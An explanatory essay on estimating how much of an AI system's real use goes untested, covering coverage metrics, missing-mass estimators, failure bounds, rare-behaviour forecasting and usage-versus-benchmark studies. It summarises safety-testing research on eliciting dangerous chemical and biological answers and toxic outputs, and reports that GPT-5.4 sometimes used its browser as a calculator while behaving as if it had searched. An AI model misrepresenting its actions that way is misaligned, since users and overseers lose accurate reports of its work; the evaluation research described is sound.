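Nobody can list all the whole numbers, but the rule "start at 0 and keep adding 1" specifies them. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) apply the same idea to problem solving in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*. They begin with a finite set $P$ of primitives, which are basic operations such as retrieving a fact, comparing two things or checking a result. A set $C$ of operators combines the primitives, for instance by putting them in sequence, repeating them or choosing between them. The closure of $P$ under $C$ is everything that can be reached by applying the operators repeatedly. Momennejad and Raileanu state that the closure has no limit if three conditions hold: at least one operator can apply to its own results, the output of each step can serve as input to the next, and later steps can reuse earlier results.

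Suppose a travel assistant has five operations: find, compare, book, cancel and ask. One sentence is enough to specify them, but they allow 9,765,625 different sequences of ten steps. The assistant could find two trains, compare them, ask the traveller, book one and cancel an old flight, even if nobody had foreseen that combination.

There is some evidence that language models contain reusable parts. Momennejad and Raileanu describe an experiment by Lippl and colleagues, who examined a model's internal activity while it planned a route between cities and found patterns corresponding to operations such as finding the nearest city. When they added one of these patterns to the model's activity during a different task, its response reliably showed the same operation. This suggests that a model can use one part in several tasks, but not that a small set of parts is enough for every task. Momennejad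 and Raileanu also give the example of the immune system, which combines a limited set of gene segments into an enormous variety of antibodies, including some that work against germs the body has never encountered.

An infinite closure can still leave a great deal out. Starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 2 produces infinitely many numbers but never an odd one. Momennejad and Raileanu accept that size is not enough, and say that the real problem is finding the smallest set of parts and rules whose closure covers "the relevant space of tasks". But checking whether a set does that requires an independent idea of which tasks are relevant, which the list was supposed to provide.

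### When a part is missing

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) object that units must exist before they can be combined. They call the difficulty of inventing new ones the *vocabulary gap*. For example, before mathematicians had negative numbers, nobody could make sense of taking 5 from 3. The travel assistant could face a similar problem if an airline started selling tickets that passengers could auction, because no sequence of finding, comparing, booking, cancelling and asking would auction a ticket.

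Cao and Yang propose two conditions that a useful new primitive has to meet. Let $\ell_V(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search can find within a fixed budget, using vocabulary $V$. If the search finds no solution, the length is infinite. Adding a primitive $\pi$ gives a larger vocabulary $V'$. The primitive must save more than it costs across a family of tasks $F$:

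$$\ell_V(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} \ell_{V'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} \ell_V(f)$$

A new primitive must reduce the total number of steps, including those needed to define it, and must also bring within reach at least one task that the search could not solve before. Suppose a primitive takes 100 steps to define and shortens each solution from 50 steps to 20. Over ten tasks, it reduces the total from 500 steps to 300. Over three tasks, it raises the total from 150 to 160, so it isn't worth having. The two conditions don't fit together well as written. If one task was previously out of reach, the total without the primitive is infinite, so any finite total with it counts as a reduction. The saving is meaningful only for tasks that the search could already solve.

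Without the budget, there may be no gap. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, a computer can build any computable function from a fixed set of elementary operations. If the travel assistant's parts were clicking, typing and reading the screen, it could auction a ticket after all, and a new primitive would only make the solution shorter and easier to find. But like the list of every English description, a set of parts this basic covers so much that a developer can't use it to predict which tasks people will bring.

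Cao and Yang mainly ask whether AI systems can invent primitives. They acknowledge that a program called DreamCoder turns recurring pieces of its solutions into reusable functions, but only for narrow kinds of task that people supply. They also say that no current system would come up with the concept of number if it had never been trained on mathematics and was shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They report no experiment to support this, and they describe their framework as mainly conceptual. A description of the task space written in advance would leave out a new primitive whether a person or a machine invented it.

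The choice of parts can also determine what a system produces from them. Cao and Yang describe the Automated Mathematician, an early program by Douglas Lenat that seemed to discover mathematical concepts by changing small programs. Much of its success later turned out to come from the programming language, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful.

A rule that generates tasks also needs an account of what a good result would be. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a formal specification as a program that can check whether another program does its job. They report a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines of code to specify this way. For other tasks, such as moderating posts on social media, people disagree about the right answer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution sets out how to change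 laws without containing every law. They cite WeBuildAI, a system in which donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity running it have a say in how donated food is allocated.

### The reasons that survive

Compositional rules can describe combinations too numerous to list, although testers still can't check them all. But the rules don't provide a natural unit. Momennejad and Raileanu allow a common sequence of steps to become a primitive, so two people could describe the same abilities with different sets of parts. The choice of parts also still reflects the expectations of whoever writes the list, as Lenat's program shows.

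Missing facts are a more serious problem, because no rule can combine a fact that nobody thought to include. The travel assistant's five operations generate millions of itineraries, but none accounts for the medicine in the traveller's bag. Any set of parts specific enough to guide testing can also miss new uses. A developer can make the parts more basic until they cover every new use, but then the parts won't help predict which uses to expect. The rules also don't include probabilities, so generating ten million travel requests doesn't show how likely the next customer is to want something else.

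## How can the untested share be estimated?

Developers can't list every request their system will receive, but they can estimate some of what they have left untested. Software testers count how many combinations of conditions their tests reach. Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next request belongs to a category nobody has seen, and can put an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that has not failed yet. All of these numbers depend on choices such as which conditions to count, how to divide requests into categories and what to call a failure.

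### Covering every pair of facts

Ten facts about a user, with five possible values each, give almost ten million contexts. Combinatorial coverage makes this manageable by counting small groups of values instead of whole contexts. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid $t$-way value combinations that appear in a set of cases, where $t$ is the number of facts in each combination. Impossible combinations, such as a two-year-old with a driving licence, are not valid.

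With $t = 2$, the tester counts pairs of values. The ten facts give 1,125 of these and each test covers 45, so the tester needs at least

$$\frac{1{,}125}{45} = 25$$

tests. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 tests are enough only if no pair of values ever repeats, and such an arrangement exists for at most six facts with five values each. Even so, a few dozen tests can cover every pair.

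The argument for testing only small groups comes from ordinary software. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites evidence that most software failures result from interactions between only a few parameters. For example, if a booking site crashes whenever a customer pays in yen and uses a voucher, any test that includes both will reveal the fault.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that require three facts at once. Suppose an assistant's travel advice is dangerous only if the traveller carries a certain medicine, changes planes in a country that bans it, and has to collect their luggage there. The tests could cover every pair of values without ever combining these three. Each test contains 120 groups of three values, so 25 tests cover at most 3,000 of the 15,000 possible groups, or 20%.

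The tester also has to divide continuous quantities, such as age, into a few ranges. If one range is "over 65", a single test may stand for everyone in it, although a dose that is safe at 66 may be dangerous at 90. A fact that is not on the list, such as whether the traveller carries medicine, doesn't affect the coverage figure.

Coverage does not give a failure rate, because it counts every combination of values equally, whether it describes half of all users or one in a billion. A passed test is also weaker evidence for a language model than for a booking site, because the model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), critics have questioned earlier uses of combinatorial coverage in deep learning.

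A variant called set difference coverage compares two sets of cases, such as last month's conversations and the developer's tests. If the conversations contained 800 pairs of values and the tests lack 200 of them, 25% of those pairs are untested. The developer can look up the 200 missing pairs and write tests for them. But the method covers only facts recorded in the logs, so it would miss a kidney disease that a user never mentioned.

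### The probability of a new category

Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 10,000 conversations and sorts them into categories by what the user wanted. The missing mass is the probability that the next conversation belongs to a category absent from the sample. The developer can't add up the probabilities of categories nobody has seen, but can estimate their total from the categories that appear exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of these in a sample of $n$, the estimate is

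$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The statistician I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimator in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

The estimate works because each conversation can be compared with the rest of the sample. If one is removed at random, the other 9,999 lack its category only if that category appeared once in the full sample. The fraction $f_1/n$ is therefore the share of conversations that would have been new to the rest of the sample. The next conversation is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 10,000 others instead of 9,999. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) explain in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* that the estimate differs from the true missing mass by at most $1/n$ on average, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

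If 1,200 categories appear once, the estimate is 12%. A single sample may be unlucky, so the developer also needs a margin of error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a bound that follows from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|M - \hat{M}| \leq \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

where $M$ is the true missing mass. For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.051. The true figure is then between about 7% and 17%.

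This bound is cautious because it must hold for every possible distribution of categories. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for large samples, the average squared error is at most about $0.62/n$ even for the least favourable distribution. With 10,000 conversations, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points.

The choice of categories can make a much larger difference. Suppose the developer had separate categories for moving a dental appointment, a haircut and a driving test. Merging these into "moving an appointment", and making similar mergers elsewhere, might leave only 150 categories that appear once. The estimate would fall from 12% to 1.5%, although the conversations are the same. The margin of error would still be about five points, because it depends only on the sample size and the confidence level.

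Neither estimate is wrong, because they use different definitions of what counts as new. For predicting failures, a category is good if success on some of its conversations is strong evidence of success on the others. Moving a dental appointment and moving a driving test can share a category if an assistant that can do the first can also do the second, but merging them may hide a gap if the driving-test site requires a licence number and a fee. Using a ready-made list, such as O\*NET's occupational tasks, sets the level of detail but doesn't show that it is the right one.

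Success in one category is sometimes no evidence about another. For example, people's birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing one person's doesn't help anyone guess another's. Kalai and colleagues use this to predict errors by base models, which are language models trained on a large body of text but not yet trained further to be assistants. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The missing mass predicts a minimum error rate here because there is no pattern to generalise from. But an assistant may handle a new kind of request well, so a missing mass of 12% doesn't mean that it will fail 12% of the time.

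### How many categories are missing?

A developer who wants to find the missing categories also needs some idea of how many there are. If $f_2$ categories appear exactly twice, an estimator that goes back to the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound on the number of unseen ones:

$$\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

With 1,200 categories that appear once and 300 that appear twice, at least about 2,390 categories remain unseen. Together they make up an estimated 12% of conversations, so each accounts for about one conversation in 20,000 on average, or less if there are more unseen categories. The developer would have to read many more conversations to find most of them.

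Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply this estimator to a search for better prompts. They collect short instructions that change a language model's behaviour, such as "no filler words", from the web, from another model's suggestions and from an automatic method for improving prompts. They estimate how many useful instructions these three sources have yet to produce. They point out that the estimate can't include instructions that none of the three would ever produce. Similarly, if a developer samples only English conversations, the estimate won't include requests that people make only in Portuguese.

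### Categories with too few examples

A category that has appeared once no longer counts towards the missing mass, but one conversation is weak evidence about how a system handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of examples, $\tau$, and ask how much of a system's use falls in categories that have fewer. They call the categories states, and define the blind-spot mass as

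$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ in use and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in a sample of $n$ cases. When $\tau$ is 1, this is the ordinary missing mass.

They then split a system's accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{Acc} = (1 - B_n(\tau))\,\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}} + B_n(\tau)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{sup}}$ is the accuracy on states with enough examples, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$ is the accuracy on the rest, the blind states. If the blind-spot mass is 0.3 and the two accuracies are 0.95 and 0.60, the overall accuracy is 0.845. If the accuracy on the blind states is unknown, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.665 to 0.965.

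Pal and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that coverage imposes on accuracy. But the equation holds for any division of cases into two groups. It gives a lower ceiling only if we assume that the system does badly on states with few examples, which may not be true of a system that generalises well.

Their experiments mostly concern wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. From one dataset, they used 1,533 five-second recordings of two people doing 14 activities, such as walking. Separating the recordings by the tilt of the chest sensor as well increased the number of states from 14 to 44, and adding three levels of movement intensity increased it to 78. The blind-spot mass rose across the same range of thresholds, although the recordings had not changed.

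They divided a second set of 1,674 recordings even more finely and reported that about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They concluded that large gaps in coverage are a general feature of deployed machine learning.

The two matching figures are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The hospital's 95% is 261 of 275 admissions, and a sample that small can hardly include five patients with each of many detailed diagnoses, while a sample of a million would include far more patients with the same diagnoses. The researchers could also choose how finely to divide the sensor recordings, so some division would probably have matched the hospital's figure. In the dataset with two people, consecutive recordings overlap by half, so they are not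 independent samples.

Pal and colleagues calculate their reported values from plug-in frequencies, although they present their measure as an application of Good-Turing estimation. They treat each state's share of the sample as its probability in use, which gives any state they have not seen a probability of zero. Their 95% is therefore the share of cases in states that appeared between one and four times. At a threshold of one, the same method would always give a blind-spot mass of zero. A Good-Turing estimate at a threshold of five would also count states that appeared exactly five times, so it would be at least as high as the published figure.

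The measure may be more useful for deciding what data to collect next. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each state's contribution by a weight for how serious a mistake would be. In their illustration, with a threshold of 150 recordings, forward and backward falls have 122 recordings each and a weight of 1, while going upstairs has 134 and a weight of 0.6. Each type of fall contributes 0.073 and going upstairs contributes 0.048, so a developer who accepted these weights would collect more recordings of falls first.

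### When no failure has occurred

A developer can also estimate failures without dividing requests into categories. Suppose an assistant has handled $n$ randomly chosen conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

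If an assistant completes 10,000 conversations without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300 failures a day.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, a fleet that has caused no deaths would have to drive

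$$\frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Engineers would surely update the software during that time, and it would then be unclear how many of the earlier miles should count towards the new version.

The limit also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles to about $6/n$. People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), each model responded 100 times to each of 90 prompts, and the models' relative failure rates changed when the definition of failure also included things such as gibberish. The definition therefore also affects the expected number of failures in use, which is a model's failure rate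 multiplied by the expected number of queries.

That design produces 9,000 responses per model, but from only 90 different prompts. If a model had no failures, the rule would put the failure rate for further responses to the same prompts below about 0.03%. The limit would be much weaker for new prompts, because even if the 90 were a random sample of what users ask, up to about 3% of all prompts could still reliably cause a failure.

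Detecting very rare failures therefore requires enormous samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a test of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is only about 10%. A developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10 million.

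### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a tester who samples one response will probably record the request as safe, but one who samples many can see that it is riskier than most. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information from repeated sampling to predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

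For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests that the relationship is often a straight line on a suitable scale. They convert each probability $p$ to a score

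$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and assume that, for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The value of $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one third. If this trend continues, $-\ln p$ falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query would then have a forecast elicitation probability of 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

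Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly with queries about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores forecast too low a risk 72% of the time, which is worse for safety because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

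These results cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The researchers also drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same artificial source, so the experiments don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found problems even without such a change, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used the method to forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested.

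One explanation is that the test can miss a rare and unusually risky kind of prompt. Suppose such prompts make up one in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, but 100,000 prompts from users will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the other prompts, however well it fits them. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can succeed.

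They propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They also prevent the model from improving the forecast by becoming riskier. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. It also reduced the highest risks about as much as training directly against them. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. These results are promising, but the training still needs examples of the rare inputs or similar ones.

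Forecasts of this kind also depend on the exact wording of the queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a query can change the probability of a rare harmful response by orders of magnitude. The paper's method can estimate that probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the query.

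### Whose requests does the sample represent?

A failure rate is meaningless unless the source of requests is stated. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists two main challenges in estimating rare behaviour: specifying an explicit, reproducible distribution of inputs, and sampling the rare behaviour. For a public assistant, the natural source is what its users type, but developers can rarely sample all of it.

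A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release by testing it on past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. They took conversations with one version of ChatGPT, removed the later part of each, and had a new model write the next response. The share of bad responses was their forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. But they included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests that came through other companies' software, so their estimates are less reliable for those kinds of use.

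In the same study, forecasts were less accurate when they came from an older and less similar source. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The old conversations were still useful for judging which problems would be common, so a sample can remain useful after users change.

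Their largest error came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the change in users' conversations would have made their predictions wrong by a factor of no more than about 2.5 for any type of misbehaviour.

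Those releases were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would cope with a sudden change in what a model can do. The effect of such a change on missing mass is easy to calculate. Suppose the estimate is 12%, and the developer then adds a feature that attracts entirely new kinds of request, which make up 5% of all conversations. The probability that the next conversation is new becomes

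$$0.95 \times 0.12 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.164$$

or 16.4%. The margin of error from the original sample doesn't allow for this, because it describes only the population that the sample came from.

The developer can check for such a change by sorting another random sample into the same categories. If the original estimate was 12% but 20% of the new conversations fall into categories absent from the first sample, either the users have changed or the people sorting the conversations have begun to divide them differently. This check is possible only after the new requests arrive, because the developer has no conversations about the feature to sample before it exists.

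## What do people use these systems for, and do the tests match?

People use general assistants mostly to write, get practical advice and look things up, and much of this is unrelated to their jobs. Tests of AI systems focus more on programming and questions with short answers that are easy to mark. Researchers have measured both the uses and the tests in some detail, but their figures depend on how finely they divide uses into categories, as estimates of missing mass do.

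### ChatGPT in 24 topics

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample was 1.5 million conversations. To protect users' privacy, an automated system sorted the messages into topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same scheme to Australian users, and lists its 24 topics in seven groups.

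| Group | Topics |
|---|---|
| Writing | Editing or critiquing the user's text; personal writing or communication; translation; arguments or summaries; fiction |
| Practical guidance | How-to advice; tutoring or teaching; creative ideas; health, fitness, beauty or self-care |
| Technical help | Mathematical calculation; data analysis; computer programming |
| Multimedia | Creating an image; analysing an image; other media |
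| Seeking information | Specific information; products to buy; cooking and recipes |
| Self-expression | Greetings and chat; relationships and personal reflection; games and role play |
| Other or unknown | Questions about the model; other; unclear |

In a study of ChatGPT use, writing, practical guidance and seeking information accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. National Review reports from the same study that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that in about two thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. It also reports that tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of all messages and programming for only 4.2%.

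Ma and colleagues analysed 37,845 WildChat conversations with users in Australia. Translation was the most common topic, and most of the conversations were work-related, whereas most ChatGPT use worldwide is not for work. WildChat's creators offered people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their transcripts, so the difference may have more to do with who accepted that offer than with Australia.

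### Claude conversations sorted by occupational task

The Anthropic Economic Index regularly matches conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to O\*NET's occupational tasks. The January 2026 edition found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, the consumer website, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February, from both Claude.ai and the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products. The top ten tasks' share of Claude.ai use had fallen to 19%. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42%, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%.

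Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Some coding had moved from the website to Claude Code, a programming tool whose traffic counts under the developer interface. Students in some countries were on holiday, and a wave of new sign-ups had brought in more casual users. People asked more questions about sports, products and home maintenance. Even so, almost all the work tasks had appeared in earlier samples.

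If the top ten of about 3,000 tasks make up 19% of use, the others share the remaining 81%, an average of about 0.027% each. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 24% chance of including a particular task with that share.

Earlier editions each covered seven days. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and also sorted them by what Claude produced, using more than 30 types of output. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). People used the same types of output for work and personal life. For example, 44% of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy were for work and 49% were personal, and the plans ranged from content strategies to workout schedules.

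Use also varied with the time of day, week and year. Personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as usual. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from May, however large, would have badly understated the demand for tax advice on 14 April.

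### Donated histories from four countries

OpenAI and Anthropic publish totals rather than the conversations behind them, so outside researchers can't reclassify the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid people to donate their complete histories for *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with OpenAI's study. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations, depending on the country, and work made up about a fifth overall.

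The researchers sorted the conversations in two ways. First, they used a language model to label them with OpenAI's 24 topics. Then they derived categories from the data, separately for each country. Software turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar lists into 500 small clusters, and merged these into 36 to 53 larger ones. Language models drafted and checked names for the larger clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. This second method revealed several local uses.

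- *India*: health and wellness was the largest cluster, at 8.0% of conversations, and ways to earn money online made up 5.7%.
- *Nigeria*: current affairs came second, at 7.0%, and religious questions were also prominent.
- *Brazil*: health and wellness made up 9.2%, and self-reflection and emotional conversations 5.5%.
- *Pakistan*: translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster, at 7.2%. Online earning made up 5.9%, and religious questions were prominent here too.

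Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that several of these clusters have no counterpart among OpenAI's 24 topics. This is true of religion, online earning and current affairs, which are split among several topics or fall under broader ones such as "specific information". But translation and health are among the 24, and the first sorting had already shown Pakistan leading in translation and Brazil in health. Those two uses disappear only in results reported for the seven groups.

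The sample is biased because two thirds of the participants were men and every participant came from Clickworker, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Their interest in earning money online may therefore be more typical of Clickworker users than of people in India or Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn against treating their percentages as national figures.

Complete histories also show how the same people's use changes over time. Among 449 users, the share of conversations in which they mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months later. The mix of requests an assistant receives can therefore change even if it gains no new users.

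One of the researchers read 100 of these expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all also contained a request. A user in Brazil pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described how a health condition was making it hard to fulfil a religious role they were preparing for. Classifying this conversation as only religion or only health would miss what the user needed help with.

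### Is the list of uses nearly complete?

At the coarsest level, the list covers every conversation by construction, because OpenAI's 24 topics include "other" and "unclear". The estimated missing mass would therefore be zero even if people began to use ChatGPT in ways nobody had imagined.

Anthropic's finding that it had seen almost all the work tasks before is more informative, because O\*NET divides work into thousands of tasks. It suggests that new work uses resembled old ones by early 2026, at least at that level of detail. However, O\*NET describes existing occupations, and Anthropic's method assigned an occupational task and an hourly wage even to simple questions about the weather and sports results. The method would probably assign a new kind of personal request to whichever job looked closest, and the list would appear as complete as before.

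The list of uses grows as the categories get finer. Translation between Urdu and English, for example, could be split into translating prescriptions, court letters and wedding invitations, and each of those could be split again. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella would have reported more uses if they had merged fewer of their small clusters.

OpenAI's "health, fitness, beauty and self-care" topic is too broad for predicting failures. It includes both a question about hair dye and a question about ibuprofen from a person with kidney disease, and a good answer to the first is weak evidence that the system will answer the second well.

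Usage studies mainly record what people ask for, so on their own they can't show in which categories success on one task predicts success on another. Anthropic also has Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded, and found higher success among experienced users, but Claude's judgement of a transcript doesn't verify that the answer was right.

### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. These benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total and require a system to act step by step in a setting such as a web browser, rather than give a single answer. The researchers had GPT-5 match each task in a sample of 10,288 to two hierarchies built from O\*NET.

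The first hierarchy covers work domains. It has 23 job families, such as legal work, which contain 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve computers. The second covers skills, with 41 broad activities such as getting information. In a manual check, agreement between the model and human annotators was about 90%. Some tasks fit more than one category, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or computing.

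The benchmarks focused overwhelmingly on computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 7.6% of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Two skills, getting information and working with computers, dominated the skills hierarchy. Weighted by how much each skill matters in each job, they account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Wang and colleagues put the total at less than 5%, but these two figures add up to 5.5%. Few examples involved interacting with other people, which most jobs require.

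Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders have favoured tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically. A program either passes or fails its tests, but it may take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision. Raji and colleagues made a similar complaint about GLUE.

The figures for management and law apply only to agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that older benchmarks, in which a system answers one question at a time, already cover many small parts of the neglected fields. Few tests require a system to do a piece of legal or managerial work from beginning to end.

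### What does 56.5% coverage mean?

Wang and colleagues found that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. They define coverage as the share of paths through a hierarchy, from the top category down to the most detailed one, that the benchmarks' examples reach. For domains, the most detailed level has thousands of entries.

Judging from the published figures, they seem to have counted at a much coarser level. The overall domain figure, 56.5%, is 13 out of 23, and every benchmark's domain figure is also a multiple of 1/23. The overall skill figure is 35 out of 41, and all but three of the individual skill figures are multiples of 1/41. Four benchmarks show the pattern, with the apparent fractions in brackets.

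| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work in many fields | 220 | 47.8% (11/23) | 58.5% (24/41) |
| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in software | 2,294 | 13.0% (3/23) | 17.1% (7/41) |
| WebShop | Shopping online | 12,251 | 8.7% (2/23) | 12.2% (5/41) |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 1,000 | 8.7% (2/23) | 44.4% (4/9) |

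TravelPlanner is one of the three exceptions. The skill hierarchy has a middle layer with nine categories, so its 44.4% probably refers to that layer and can't be compared with GDPval's 58.5%.

The paper's appendix doesn't state the level of counting, but it gives a second, much higher set of coverage figures based on the Chao estimator for unseen categories. WebShop's figure for domains is 89.5%, although it reaches only two of the 23 job families. Presumably, this means the sample already includes 89.5% of the categories that would appear if the researchers kept sampling WebShop's tasks. That is evidence that the sample is representative of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is representative of human work.

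If the main figures count job families, a single example is enough to cover a whole family. The average family contains about 32 occupations and 252 computer-related tasks. Thirteen examples, one from each of 13 families, would produce the following figures if each example matched one task:

$$\frac{13}{23} = 56.5\% \qquad \frac{13}{743} = 1.7\% \qquad \frac{13}{5{,}806} = 0.2\%$$

These are the shares of families, occupations and tasks. The real benchmarks surely cover far more than 0.2% of the tasks, but we can't work out how much more from the 56.5% figure. Skill coverage is higher partly because the 41 activities are so general that one example can involve several of them. Almost any computer task, for instance, involves getting information.

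Even this coarse comparison of benchmarks shows that adding more examples of the same kind does little for coverage. GDPval's 220 tasks span 11 job families, while WebShop's more than 12,000 span two.

### What people ask about climate change

A benchmark on the right subject can still contain the wrong kinds of question. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared 6,070 questions that people had asked AI systems with 3,083 from the ClimaQA benchmark. The users' questions came from WildChat, from another public collection of chatbot conversations, and from a specialised system that members of the French public had used.

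A language model labelled each question with up to three topics, three purposes and three expected forms of answer, in order of relevance. Earlier labels counted for more. If a question had three topics, for example, they received weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Averaging these weights over a collection gives a share for each topic. Liu and colleagues then compared collections by cosine similarity:

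$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

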